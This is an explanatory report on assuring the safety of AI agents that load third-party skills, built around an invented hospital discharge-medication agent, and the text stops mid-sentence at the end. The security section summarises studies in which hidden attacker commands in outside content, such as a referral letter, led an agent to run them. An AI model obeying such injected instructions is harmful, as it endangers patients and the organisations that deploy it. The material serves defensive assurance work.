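# Assuring the safety of AI agents that load third-party skills in medicine and other high-stakes work

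## Agent skills, safety cases and medical software rules

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by opening files, querying a database or running a program. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent opens when a task calls for it. One skill might explain how to fill in a PDF form, another how to lower a drug dose for a patient with weak kidneys. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the format on October 16, 2025, and made it an open standard that December. By March 2026 many other agents could use it, according to a security guide from the software company Red Hat. In *Agent Skills*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified."

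Anyone can write a skill. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites a count in which one public listing grew from 2,179 skills to 40,285 in 20 days in early 2026. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the largest listing at more than 700,000. An organisation can give its agent a new ability by copying in a folder, without changing the model. This is convenient, but a hospital then has more trouble showing that its agent is safe, because the agent may include a stranger's skill that was added after last month's tests.

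### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official definition of the format, requires only one file in a skill's folder, SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header, which must give a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024. The description should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The body below the header holds the instructions and has no set format. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents, and templates or data files. A version number is optional and appears in the specification only as an example of extra information an author might add.

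Two things act on these files. The host model is the language model that reads them and decides what to do. The harness is the software around the model that lists the skills, supplies tools and enforces permissions. Loading happens in three stages:

1. At startup, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the model's context, which is the text the model works from. Each skill costs about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).
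2. When the model judges that a skill fits the task, it opens the body. The specification recommends keeping this under 5,000 tokens.
3. The agent opens or runs the bundled files last, and only if the task needs them.

In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a user asks for a summary of a PDF. The model already has a one-line description of a PDF skill in its context, so it opens that skill's SKILL.md. It does not open the separate form-filling guide because the task involves no form. When a skill includes a script, the agent runs it and only the output enters the context, so the model may never read the code.

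This design saves a great deal of text, but the model must decide whether to load a skill from only its name and description. Its decision can also vary from run to run. Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions*, a guide for skill authors, therefore suggests trying each test request about three times, and by default passes a skill that loads in more than half of the runs. That threshold may be adequate for a spreadsheet helper, but it is very low for a skill that checks doses. Loading is even less reliable when a task needs several skills. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Roulette*, point out that if four skills each load with a probability of 0.6, independently of one another, all four load only about 13% of the time. Even at 0.95 each, all four load only about 81% of the time.

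### Why an unopened skill still matters

Every skill's description is in the context from the start, so a skill can change what the agent does even if the model never opens it. Tank and Nama (2026) looked for this effect in *The Regression Tax*. They ran three agents on 486 office tasks, first with no skills and then with each of three skill libraries. Adding a library turned failure into success 553 times and success into failure 324 times. They then studied 81 of the new failures closely, all from questions about US Treasury documents. In 14 of them, the model had opened no skill, but there were signs that a description had influenced it, such as a change in behavior that matched an idea in the description. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Tank and Nama ran each task only once per condition, so some of the changes may be chance, and the classification rests on their reading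 of the logs.

Liu and colleagues ran a more controlled test, in which they kept 82 tasks and each task's relevant skills fixed and added irrelevant skills. With 1,000 irrelevant skills installed, the share of relevant skills that agents opened fell from 73.6% to 27.4%, and the share of runs in which they opened no skill rose from 9.3% to 51.6%. On ten of the tasks, the researchers then replaced the irrelevant skills' descriptions with meaningless placeholders of about the same length, and the share of relevant skills opened rose from 18.3% to 63.3%. So the drop came mostly from what the descriptions meant rather than the amount of text.

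Few hospitals would install 1,000 skills, and with ten irrelevant ones the drop was much smaller, from 73.5% to 67.8% on a slightly larger set of tasks. The starting point may be more worrying for a small installation, because agents left about a quarter of the relevant skills unopened even when no others were installed. Newer models may do better, and Lee and colleagues have planned 20,400 trials on them. A correct final result also doesn't prove that the agent used its skills. In a smaller check with 1,000 irrelevant skills, Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly as many tasks as before (62.2%, against 64.9%) while opening far fewer of the relevant skills.

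### How a skill differs from a tool, a library and a model update

A tool carries out an operation. For example, a laboratory-results tool takes a patient number and returns the latest blood tests. A skill supplies know-how that the tool does not, such as when to look at the results and what to do if they are a week old. Zhou and colleagues make the same distinction.

A software library is a closer comparison, since it is also a package that somebody else wrote and maintains. But a program calls a library function by name, and a developer can test the function alone by giving it an input and checking the output. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) explains why a skill cannot be tested this way, except for any bundled scripts, which are ordinary code. The rest of the skill is text that has no effect until a model reads it, so a developer has to test the model and the skill together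 on a task, over several runs, and the result is a pass rate. A pass rate measured on one host model is therefore not a result for the same skill on another.

Either a model update or an added skill can alter what an agent does for a patient. An update changes the model itself and can shift its behavior on every task, while a skill changes only what the model reads. This difference gives limited reassurance to someone who has to vouch for the agent.

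Firm wording also doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow a skill. The model may read an instruction such as "always check for allergies" and skip it, or never open the skill that contains it. Destefanis recommends putting any step that must happen every time into the harness instead, as a hook. A hook is a command that runs automatically at a fixed point, such as just before the agent uses a tool, and can block the action.

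### A hospital agent with twelve skills

The rest of the discussion uses one invented example. A hospital has an agent that drafts the list of medicines a patient will take home and the accompanying letter. Its intended use, meaning the purpose, users, patients and setting for which the hospital offers it, covers adults on general medical wards but not pregnant patients or people on chemotherapy. A doctor and a pharmacist check every draft, and the doctor signs the prescription.

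The agent has twelve skills, which make up its installed set. Four of them matter most here:

- The kidney-function skill, from a university research group, estimates from blood tests how well the patient's kidneys clear drugs.
- The dosing skill, from a software vendor, proposes a dose for each medicine.
- The drug-interaction skill, from an independent developer, looks for medicines that are dangerous in combination.
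- The discharge-letter skill, from the hospital's own staff, puts the result into a letter for the patient and the family doctor.

The other eight cover jobs such as allergies, the hospital's list of approved medicines, and follow-up blood tests. Skills from outside the hospital are third-party skills. The hospital puts the parts together and brings the agent into use, which makes it the integrator. What it has to vouch for is a configuration, the exact versions of everything in this table:

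| Part | In the discharge-medication agent |
|---|---|
| Host model | One commercial language model |
| Harness | The software that lists and loads skills and enforces permissions |
| Installed set | The twelve skills, with their scripts and reference files |
| Tools | Access to the patient record, laboratory results and a drug database |
| Permissions | The agent may read one patient's record and save a draft; it may not prescribe or send anything |
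| Reference data | The list of approved medicines and the contents of the drug database |

There is little clinical evidence so far to support real agents of this kind. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped more than 500 studies of medical agents, some on drug safety. Most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old patient data and small panels of experts.

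### Safety cases

How would the hospital persuade a regulator, or its own pharmacists, that the agent is safe enough to use? Many industries answer that question with a safety case. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, take their definition from a UK defence standard: a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is safe enough for one stated use in one stated setting. A claim states what is supposed to be true, the evidence is what people have measured or checked, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A very small safety case for the discharge agent might read:

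- Claim: the agent's drafts do not expose patients to an unacceptable risk of a wrong dose.
- Argument: the dosing skill adjusts each dose for kidney function, and a pharmacist catches the errors that remain.
- Evidence: results from 500 past discharges, and a trial of how often pharmacists spot errors planted in drafts.

A real safety case would run to many pages and break the claim into smaller ones. Even the short version is useful, because a critic can see which assumptions to question, such as whether the agent opened the dosing skill in those 500 cases, or whether pharmacists check as carefully on a busy Friday as they did in the trial.

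Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after their own disasters. Under this approach, the regulator sets the goal, and the people who build and run the system have to show how they meet it. This suits fast-moving technology, where a detailed rulebook would soon be out of date. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge weaknesses. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Industries have adopted safety cases largely because they seem sensible, and critics note that there is little robust evidence that they work.

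According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), traditional safety cases rely on a fairly stable product, a fairly stable body of evidence, and changes that people manage. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts AI systems, which keep changing, with aircraft software, which developers freeze after certification. A skill that updates itself changes the product without people managing the change, and may leave the hospital with evidence about an agent it no longer runs. One response is a modular safety argument, whose parts people can revise separately.

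### How medical software stays safe through change

Makers of medical device software have long had to manage change, and their method has four main parts. First, they define the intended use, because software that is safe for one group of patients may be dangerous for another. Second, they manage risk, a process described in the international standard ISO 14971. The manufacturer identifies how the product could hurt someone, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, adds controls, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It repeats this after release as reports come in. Third, they keep records. Under IEC 62304, the standard for the software life cycle, the manufacturer must know which version of each component went into each release. The same standard classifies software by the harm it could cause and uses the term SOUP for components without adequate development records.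 Fourth, they control changes by approving each one, assessing its effect on the known risks, and testing the result before it reaches patients. The US Food and Drug Administration can also agree to certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, propose applying this discipline to skills. Each skill would have a card recording its intended use, version, known failures and validation status. Any change to a model, prompt, knowledge base or set of rules would produce a new version, and the people in charge would check what depends on it before release. They also warn that two skills can each pass validation and still be incompatible, for instance because they assume different patients or time windows. Their definition of a skill is broader than the folder format described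 above. Their worked example, nine skills for osteoporosis care, is a design that nobody has yet put into practice.

Publicly available skills fall far short of this. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 557 healthcare skills by 233 authors on one public platform. Only 163 contained any disclaimer or statement of scope. The count is approximate because a language model labelled the skills, but a hospital should expect to write down the intended use of many third-party skills itself.

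### One body of evidence, many configurations

The hospital gathers its evidence for one configuration. If each of the twelve skills then changes four times a year, that makes 48 new configurations a year, not counting changes to the host model, the harness or the drug database. Many of these updates will be harmless, but the size of an edit is a poor guide to which ones. Even a single sentence added to a skill's description is in the model's context on every task, including tasks for which the model never opens that skill.

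The skill an agent uses can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Red Hat warns that an automatic upgrade can bring malicious code or new vulnerabilities into a skill that was safe at first. Agent Skills' *adding skills support*, a guide for harness developers, notes that a harness that reads a skill's body only when the model opens the skill will pick up any edits made in the meantime. If two skills share a name, the harness uses one and hides the other, so a new folder can displace an old one. Pinning a skill, which means fixing it to one recorded version, prevents silent updates, but the skill will still need updating when a dosing guideline changes or somebody finds a mistake.

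*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets the goal that developers and the organisations that use their agents should be able to tell whether an agent in operation still matches the one they validated or has drifted. The hospital also needs to work out which of its evidence still holds after a change and which it has to gather again. Repeating every test and trial 48 times a year would probably cost more than the agent is worth, but relying on the old results after every update would be reckless.

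## Choosing which third-party skills to admit

Every skill the hospital installs adds to the evidence it has to keep current, so it needs a way to decide which ones to accept. A sensible procedure has four steps:

1. Decide whether the agent, or any of its functions, is legally a medical device.
2. Rank the skill by the harm it could do to a patient.
3. Ask for evidence in proportion to that harm.
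4. Record exactly which version the hospital accepted, and on what conditions.

The method comes mostly from medical software rules that do not mention agent skills, so applying it takes some judgment.

### Is the agent a medical device?

In the United States, the answer depends on what each function of the software is for. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains when software that advises clinicians falls outside the legal definition of a device. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

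1. It does not process medical images, signals, or patterns of repeated readings such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a blood result in the patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

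Some of the discharge agent's functions fairly clearly fall outside the FDA's definition of a medical device. The FDA's examples of software that is not a device include warnings about drug interactions and software that helps a clinician assemble discharge papers. But software that gives medical recommendations directly to patients is a device. The discharge-letter skill is probably safe from being classed as a device while a doctor checks every letter, but it would not be if the agent started answering patients' questions.

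The kidney-function skill is harder to classify. A single blood result counts as medical information, but a series of results can count as a pattern. In the FDA's examples, software that estimates the size of a heart attack from repeated troponin readings over 24 hours is a device, but software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluids is not. An ordinary-looking update that made the kidney-function skill track results several times a day would put it somewhere between these examples, and so could change its legal status.

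The dosing skill raises the most doubt because it proposes one dose for each medicine. Under the third criterion, software that gives a specific treatment instruction, rather than options to consider, is a device. When only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA uses "enforcement discretion", meaning it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider. But the law firm Covington points out in *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) that the guidance does not define how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate. For many medicines, a doctor could reasonably choose between two doses.

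The vendor could argue that its skill only repeats the dose adjustments in each drug's approved labeling, which the FDA treats as reference information. That argument is much weaker if the skill combines several sources or adjusts for factors the labeling does not cover.

The FDA could also withdraw the exception. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) compare the new guidance with the 2022 version, which clearly treated software with a single specific output as a device. The FDA has not said that such software now meets the third criterion. It has only chosen not to regulate some of it. A cautious hospital would therefore treat the dosing function as a device and take advice from the FDA or a regulatory lawyer. A hospital outside the United States would have to start from its own country's law.

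The fourth criterion affects how the agent presents its work. The FDA recommends that the software identify the information it used, explain its method in plain language, and point out missing data. A language model can write a convincing explanation that does not match how it reached the dose. So the draft should show the blood result with its date, the applicable dosing rule, and the output of any script that did the calculation.

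### When only some functions are devices

The discharge agent probably combines functions that are devices with functions that are not, a situation that FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) covers. If the FDA reviewed the dosing function, it would not also review the letter-writing function just because the two are in one product, but it could ask how the letter-writing function affects the dosing function. For every unreviewed function, the manufacturer has to determine whether it affects the dosing function's safety or effectiveness and, if so, whether the effect could be harmful.

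The policy suggests questions to help with the first part. They were written for conventional software, but several carry over to the discharge agent:

| Question | Answer for the discharge agent |
|---|---|
| Does the other function supply data for a critical calculation? | Yes. The dosing skill uses the estimate from the kidney-function skill. |
| Do the functions share memory? | In effect, yes. The model's context holds text from every installed skill. |
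| Do they share an output screen? | Yes. The doses and the letter's wording appear in the same draft. |

The FDA recommends separating the reviewed function from the others as far as possible. Where the manufacturer can't separate them, it should explain the connections in its hazard analysis and add controls. For cybersecurity, it should assume that someone could use another function to interfere with the reviewed one, deliberately or by accident. The same assessment applies to later changes. So if the hospital's staff rewrite the discharge-letter skill, they should document whether the new version could affect the doses, even if that skill was never reviewed.

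### Ranking a skill by possible harm

IEC 62304 has three safety classes, based on the worst harm the software could contribute to:

| Class | Worst outcome |
|---|---|
| A | No injury, or a risk that is acceptable once safeguards outside the software are counted |
| B | An injury that is not serious |
| C | Death or serious injury |

The manufacturer must assume the software will fail and consider what would then happen to the patient. It cannot argue for a lower class by saying failures are rare. An overdose of a blood thinner can kill, so the discharge agent starts in class C, which requires the most design and testing records.

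Under the version amended in 2015, safeguards outside the software, including clinical procedures, can lower its class. A doctor and a pharmacist check every draft, but the hospital would need good evidence that they catch the errors before using those checks to justify class A. The FDA warns about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems. Until a trial shows that the checks work, class C is the safer choice.

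These classes come from the 2006 standard and its 2015 amendment. The standards committee was still drafting a second edition in 2025, so the hospital should check which edition its regulator accepts and record that edition.

An integrator might be tempted to rank skills by their technical permissions instead, and to worry most about skills that run commands or send data. Permissions matter for security, but they are a poor guide to clinical harm. In their census of public healthcare skills, published in May 2026, Xu and colleagues started with 58,159 skills on ClawHub, a large public platform, and found 557 that concerned healthcare. They rated how much each skill does without the user's control and how much its output could affect a clinical decision:

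| Effect on clinical decisions | Passive tool | Active assistant | Delegated executor | Supervised actor | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives decisions | 0 | 23 | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Influences decisions | 2 | 80 | 110 | 59 | 0 |
| Informs decisions | 15 | 17 | 27 | 7 | 0 |
| No clinical effect | 21 | 47 | 87 | 29 | 0 |

More than half of the skills (307) influence or drive clinical decisions. The only fully autonomous one is an emergency skill that can call for help and broadcast the user's location if the user does not respond. Of the 56 skills that drive decisions, 43 are assistants or delegated executors, the two intermediate levels of autonomy, which reviewers checking permissions might approve quickly.

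Xu and colleagues also rated each skill's general technical risk and found only eight to be critical, meaning they could, for example, delete data or run arbitrary code. A hospital that looked only for critical technical risk would therefore miss at least 299 of the 307 skills that influence or drive decisions. The researchers did not publish a table of technical risk against clinical effect, so it is unclear how closely the two are related. GPT-5.4 assigned all the labels, with no reported human check. Whatever the exact counts, a technical screen can miss dangerous skills, because even a skill that only produces text could lead a doctor to double a dose.

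The disclaimers or statements of scope in 163 skills may offer limited protection, since existing disclaimers often just tell the user to verify the output. Five contributors wrote a third of the 557 public skills, and one of them wrote 80. Patients and other consumers were the most common intended users (37.1%), compared with 20.3% for clinicians. A hospital considering a public skill should first check whether its author had hospital patients in mind.

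### Can skills in one context count as segregated?

IEC 62304 allows a manufacturer to divide software into parts. Each part takes the safety class of the whole system unless the manufacturer documents why it belongs in a lower one and how it is segregated from the rest. The standard's example of segregation is software running on separate processors that share no resources.

The hospital probably can't use this rule to put the discharge-letter skill in class A on the grounds that it only arranges text, if the skill shares a context with the dosing skill. The model processes both as parts of one text. If the letter skill includes the instruction "keep the medicines list short and simple," the model might leave out the instruction to halve a dose after five days. Neither skill contains an error, and no software boundary prevents one from affecting the other.

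Loading skills only on demand does not fully separate the letter skill from the dose calculation. The letter skill's description is in the agent's context from the start and, as Liu, Chen and Zhang's experiment showed, can affect which skills the agent opens. If the agent has already opened the letter skill, its instructions usually stay in context for the rest of the task. The standard also requires the manufacturer to assume failure when it assigns a class, and segregation has to work when something goes wrong, even if good models rarely confuse one skill's instructions with another's, as may well be true.

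The harness can run the dosing script as a separate process, give it a fixed set of inputs, and stop other skills from changing its files. That could support a segregation argument for the script itself. But the script's answer then goes back into the shared context, where the model could copy it wrongly, so the harness would also need to compare the dose in the finished draft with the script's dose.

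All twelve skills in the discharge agent should take class C by default, even those that look harmless. This takes a lot of work, which is a good reason to keep the installed set small. The class sets a minimum for the hospital's records, but staff can still spend far more time testing the dosing skill than the letter skill, because a dosing error is more dangerous and harder for a reader to notice than an awkward sentence.

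### Treating a skill as SOUP

Most third-party skills fit IEC 62304's description of SOUP, software of unknown provenance. The standard lets manufacturers use SOUP, but in every safety class they have to plan how they will handle later updates and identify the component by title, manufacturer, and a unique label such as a version number. In classes B and C, they also have to state what they need the component to do, list the hardware and software it depends on, and review the faults its supplier has published. These duties are quite easy to apply to a database program, but they need some adaptation for a SKILL.md file.

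**Stated requirements.** The hospital should write its own requirements for a skill rather than rely on the description in the SKILL.md file, which is written to help a model decide when to load the skill. For the dosing skill, the hospital might require a dose within the range its pharmacists have agreed for each medicine, and no dose if the patient's weight is missing or the kidney result is more than seven days old. It should also state how often the agent must open the skill when a medicine needs a dose.

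A skill's list of dependencies should include the host model, the harness, the tools the skill calls, the drug database, and any other skills whose output it uses.

**Version records.** An author can edit a skill without changing its version number, and some skills may not have one. A cryptographic hash is a safer label. It is a short code calculated from the contents of the files, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. The hash should cover the entire folder, because a change to a dosing table in a reference file matters as much as a change to the main instructions. It will not cover anything the skill downloads while running, so the hospital should reject skills that fetch instructions or dosing tables from the internet.

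**Known faults.** Suppliers of established software often publish lists of known faults. The author of a free skill may not, and a missing list is little evidence that the skill has no faults. Public vulnerability databases record security flaws in code, so they would not show that a skill overestimates kidney function in frail patients with little muscle. The hospital should ask the author for a written list, read any public problem reports, and add the faults it finds in its own tests. If an author will not answer questions about known faults, that is probably reason enough to refuse a class C skill.

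The clinical skill card proposed by Xu, Bao and colleagues could hold much of this information, but someone at the hospital still has to check that it is true.

### How much can an audit show?

A hospital short of time might prefer to rely on an outside audit. Hou, Lao and colleagues (2026) report the best available test of this idea for medical skills in *MedSkillAudit*. They built a tool that combines a checking program with an agent running on Claude, and used it on 75 medical research skills, for tasks such as literature reviews, study design and data analysis. These are not clinical skills, so the results apply only indirectly to one like the dosing skill.

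The tool starts with veto gates, checks that a skill must pass whatever its other merits. At the first gate, it rejects a skill that crashes in more than 20% of runs, lacks a valid SKILL.md file, gives results that vary at random, or contains unsafe code. It then runs the skill on three to seven test inputs. At the second gate, it checks for invented citations or data, diagnostic conclusions the skill should not draw, basic errors of method, and code that does not work. This gate does not apply to the general utility skills, which make up a fifth of the sample.

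A skill that passes gets a score out of 100:

Final score = 0.4 × static score + 0.6 × dynamic score

The static score rates the written package and its code, and the dynamic score is the average result on the test inputs. A skill with a static score of 95 and a dynamic score of 65 gets 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 65 = 77. The tool rates 85 or more as ready for production, 75 to 84 as suitable for limited release, and 60 to 74 as suitable only for a beta test, and it rejects anything lower. In this example, a well-written package lifts a skill with mediocre test results into limited release. The veto gates are meant to prevent good documentation from offsetting a dangerous fault in the same way.

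Two experts also scored each skill. Hou and colleagues combined the ratings and found that 43 of the 75 skills (57.3%) fell below the limited-release threshold. One rejected skill returned made-up data as if it had come from a real funding database. Another ran a gene analysis with annotations for the wrong species. The tool's second gate caught six skills whose documentation looked complete but whose code did not work, which is a strong reason to run a skill before accepting it.

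The experts often disagreed. Agreement between their scores was only 0.300, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Their scores for the same skill differed by an average of 13.8 points, enough to move a skill from limited release to beta. The largest gap was 50.6 points. They chose different release levels for 47 of the 75 skills, and all twelve skills that were eventually rejected needed a further decision to settle a disagreement.

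The tool's agreement with the combined expert score was higher, at 0.449, but this does not show that the tool is a better judge than an expert. An average of two opinions contains less random error than one opinion, so it is easier to agree with, and the uncertainty ranges for the two figures overlap widely. The tool did slightly worse on the release level, which is the decision that matters most. It chose the same level as the combined experts for 29.3% of skills, while the two experts matched each other for 37.3%. On academic writing skills, the tool tended to give low scores where the experts gave high ones, partly because it treated cautious scientific wording as a sign of AI-written text.

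Two experts auditing the same skill could easily reach different answers, so an overall score of 78 from one expert is weak grounds for admitting it, and a certificate that gives only the score is weaker still. The individual findings are more useful because anyone can check whether a script crashes or a citation exists. The experts in Hou and colleagues' study had no practice session to agree on what each score meant, but the team plans to add one. A hospital could do the same by having its reviewers rate a few example skills together first. It should also keep both reviewers' opinions on record, because a strong disagreement may mean that only one of them noticed a danger.

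The scoring rules also need to fit the job. Hou and colleagues found that their general rules penalised software for stopping when it received invalid data, although stopping is often the right response in scientific work. A dosing skill that cannot find the patient's weight, for example, should stop.

For doses, the hospital can rely less on opinion, because pharmacists can agree on an acceptable range for each past patient before they see the agent's answer. If the agent makes no serious errors on 200 past patients, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%, by a common statistical rule. Running each case three times helps show whether the agent is consistent, but the sample is still 200 patients. The result applies only to the configuration tested.

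### Security scans

The hospital also needs to check a skill for security flaws, and large studies of public skills can help it decide where to look. The rates they report vary a lot with what each study counts. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills, using a definition that ranges from password theft to poor habits such as not specifying a library's exact version. It found patterns that strongly suggested malicious intent in 5.2% of the skills. Skills with scripts had about twice the odds of containing a vulnerability as skills with instructions only. About 13% of the alerts from the study's scanner were false, and the scanner missed about 18% of the vulnerable skills in a hand-checked sample.

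*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) examined accidental flaws in 48,682 skills on ClawHub and tested whether an attacker could exploit them. The researchers found 1,555 skills that depended on a library version with a known security flaw, but input from an agent could reach the flawed function in only 3.0% of them. Flaws in scripts that skill authors wrote themselves were much more dangerous. The researchers confirmed such flaws in 315 skills, and they could exploit 21 of the 22 flagged flaws they tried in a test environment.

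They then gave an agent 200 of the flagged skills, along with outside content that hid an attacker's commands. In a hospital, that content might be a referral letter from another clinic. The agent ran the attacker's commands in 48.5% of the cases, but almost always in its own command line before the skill had started. The commands reached a flaw in the skill in only 5.0%. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, so these rates may not hold for newer ones. The hospital can remove much of this danger by having the harness pass inputs directly to a script instead of through the command line, which would protect every skill at once.

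These results suggest that reviewers should first read the skill's own scripts and any installation commands in SKILL.md, which contained far more risky commands than the separate installer files did. They can then check whether the vulnerable code behind each library alert is reachable. They shouldn't count on skill authors to fix the remaining problems. When Li and colleagues looked again after six months, more than half of the skills with vulnerable libraries had a new version, but authors had removed only 1.7% of the library problems.

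### An admission record for the dosing skill

The last step is to put the decision in writing, so that whoever handles the next update can see what the hospital accepted and why. For the invented discharge agent, a completed record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Skill and supplier | Dosing skill, version 2.3.1, from the software vendor |
| Exact version | Pinned to a hash of the whole folder: SKILL.md, one script and one dosing table |
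| Purpose | Propose a dose for each discharge medicine, for a doctor and a pharmacist to check |
| Patients | Adults on general medical wards; not pregnant patients or people on chemotherapy |
| Device status | Treat as a device function. For many medicines more than one dose is reasonable, so the FDA's exception may not apply. |
| Safety class | C. A wrong dose could kill, and the hospital has not yet shown that staff catch enough errors to justify a lower class. |
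| Requirements | Keep doses within the pharmacists' agreed ranges. Give no dose if the weight is missing or the kidney result is over seven days old. |
| Depends on | The current host model and harness, the patient record, the drug database, and the kidney-function skill |
| Known faults | The vendor lists two: unreliable doses for patients with very little muscle, and rounding errors for liquid medicines. |
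| Clinical tests | 200 past patients, three runs each. The agent opened the skill in 579 of 600 runs. When it did, it made no serious errors, but in three patients a dose fell slightly outside the agreed range. |
| Security review | No unsafe commands in the script. One library has a known flaw that the agent's input cannot reach; the vendor has agreed to update it. |
| Reviewers' opinions | The pharmacist would admit the skill with conditions. The safety officer would wait for the vendor to fix the rounding error. |
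| Decision | Admit to testing with the full installed set, but not yet for use with patients |
| Conditions | The harness blocks any draft for which the dosing script has not run. Pharmacists set the doses themselves for liquid medicines and for patients with very little muscle. |
| Review again | When the skill, the host model, a skill it depends on or a dosing guideline changes, and after six months in any case |
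| Signed by | Chief pharmacist and clinical safety officer, with the date |

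## Writing a safety case in which one skill can change

The dosing skill's admission record allows the hospital to test it alongside the other eleven. Before the agent goes onto a ward, the hospital also needs a safety case for all twelve skills together, and staff must be able to repair that case whenever a skill changes. They could organise it in three ways:

- one argument for the whole frozen configuration
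- a modular argument, with a separate part for each skill
- a living case, whose evidence staff keep refreshing after release

The discharge agent probably needs a mixture, because software can keep the skills' calculations apart but cannot separate the instructions that the model reads.

### Drawing the argument

Long safety arguments are hard to follow in prose, so many engineers draw them in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York created in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from a British association called the Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines six main elements:

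| Element | Shape | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The risk of a wrong dose is acceptable. |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How smaller goals support a larger one | Argue over each cause of a wrong dose |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Test results from 200 past patients |
| Context | Rounded box | The scope of a claim | Adults on general medical wards |
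| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement offered without support | The risk analysis found every serious hazard. |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a choice | Pharmacists agreed the dose ranges in advance. |

A solid-headed arrow leads from a goal to whatever supports it, and a hollow-headed arrow leads to its context. A hollow diamond under a goal means that nobody has developed its support yet. Drawing an argument makes its weak steps easier to find but, as SCSC points out, does not make the argument true.

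A drawing for a large system can become unmanageable. Kelly (2001) extended the notation in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* so that engineers could divide an argument into modules. When one module relies on a claim that another module supports, the drawing shows that claim as an "away goal" with the other module's name. Each module has an interface that lists its claims, evidence and context, and the support it needs from elsewhere.

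Kelly wanted the interface to show all of a module's context, including assumptions made deep in the argument. He cited the Ariane 5 rocket as a warning. It was destroyed in 1996 after software reused from Ariane 4 encountered flight conditions that the software's designers had not allowed for.

### What each design costs when a skill changes

A single argument for a frozen configuration is the easiest to write. It also suits the way an agent works, because the main evidence comes from testing the complete agent. But problems start with the first update. Kelly saw two unattractive options for aircraft computers that can run many combinations of programs. Engineers could argue for one combination and start again after each change, or try to cover every combination in advance. With twelve skills and only two approved versions of each, the hospital would have 2¹² = 4,096 combinations to cover.

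The hospital may not even be able to keep the configuration unchanged. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that the companies that provide commercial language models can update them without notice.

A single argument can also fail because it is too large. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) describe an attempt to write a single argument for the safe navigation of a self-steering ferry. They work for DNV, a Norwegian company that assesses ships and other technology. The argument needed too many claims with too many connections, and some of the companies involved did not want to share all their details with each other. A hospital could easily meet the same reluctance from its dosing vendor.

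A modular argument should limit how far a change spreads. Kelly illustrates this with two programs, A and B, that share a computer. The safety case has one module for each program, one for their interactions and one for the whole system.

- If engineers rewrite program A but it keeps all its promises to the other modules, they revise only A's module.
- If A now interacts with B differently, they revise A's module and the interaction module. B's module can stay as it is if the interaction module still supports what B relies on.
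- If they change how the computer shares out memory, they may have to revise all four.

In a larger avionics example, Kelly expected a change to one program to affect one module and leave 13 unchanged. This estimate comes from an illustrative argument, so it is not evidence of how much work a real project would save.

The hospital could greatly reduce the number of test runs by retesting only the changed skill and the complete agent after each update. Suppose it tests each of its 12 skills with 600 runs, as it did for the dosing skill, and the complete agent with another 600. Repeating everything after an update takes 12 × 600 + 600 = 7,800 runs, while the smaller set of tests takes 1,200. Over 48 updates a year, that is 374,400 runs against 57,600. But the hospital can skip the tests of the other eleven skills only if it has good reason to think that their results still hold.

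A living case deals with the separate problem of evidence going out of date without anyone noticing. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that stores a GSN argument in a form that software can search. If someone marks an assumption as invalid, the tool also marks the claims that depend on it. It does not automatically restore those claims if the assumption becomes valid again, which is sensible because they may have other faults. Staff could also use it to find all evidence more than 180 days old, which would suit the hospital's six-monthly reviews.

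*Accountable partial understanding* proposes measuring "invalidation latency", in effect how long a claim stays in force after one of its assumptions fails. If a vendor changes a skill on Monday and the hospital withdraws the old test results on Thursday, the latency is three days. That is too long for a dosing skill, so a living safety case still needs pinned versions and tests before release. Keeping the case up to date also takes a lot of work, and Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues warn that a badly managed case can create false confidence.

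The three designs would handle some typical changes like this:

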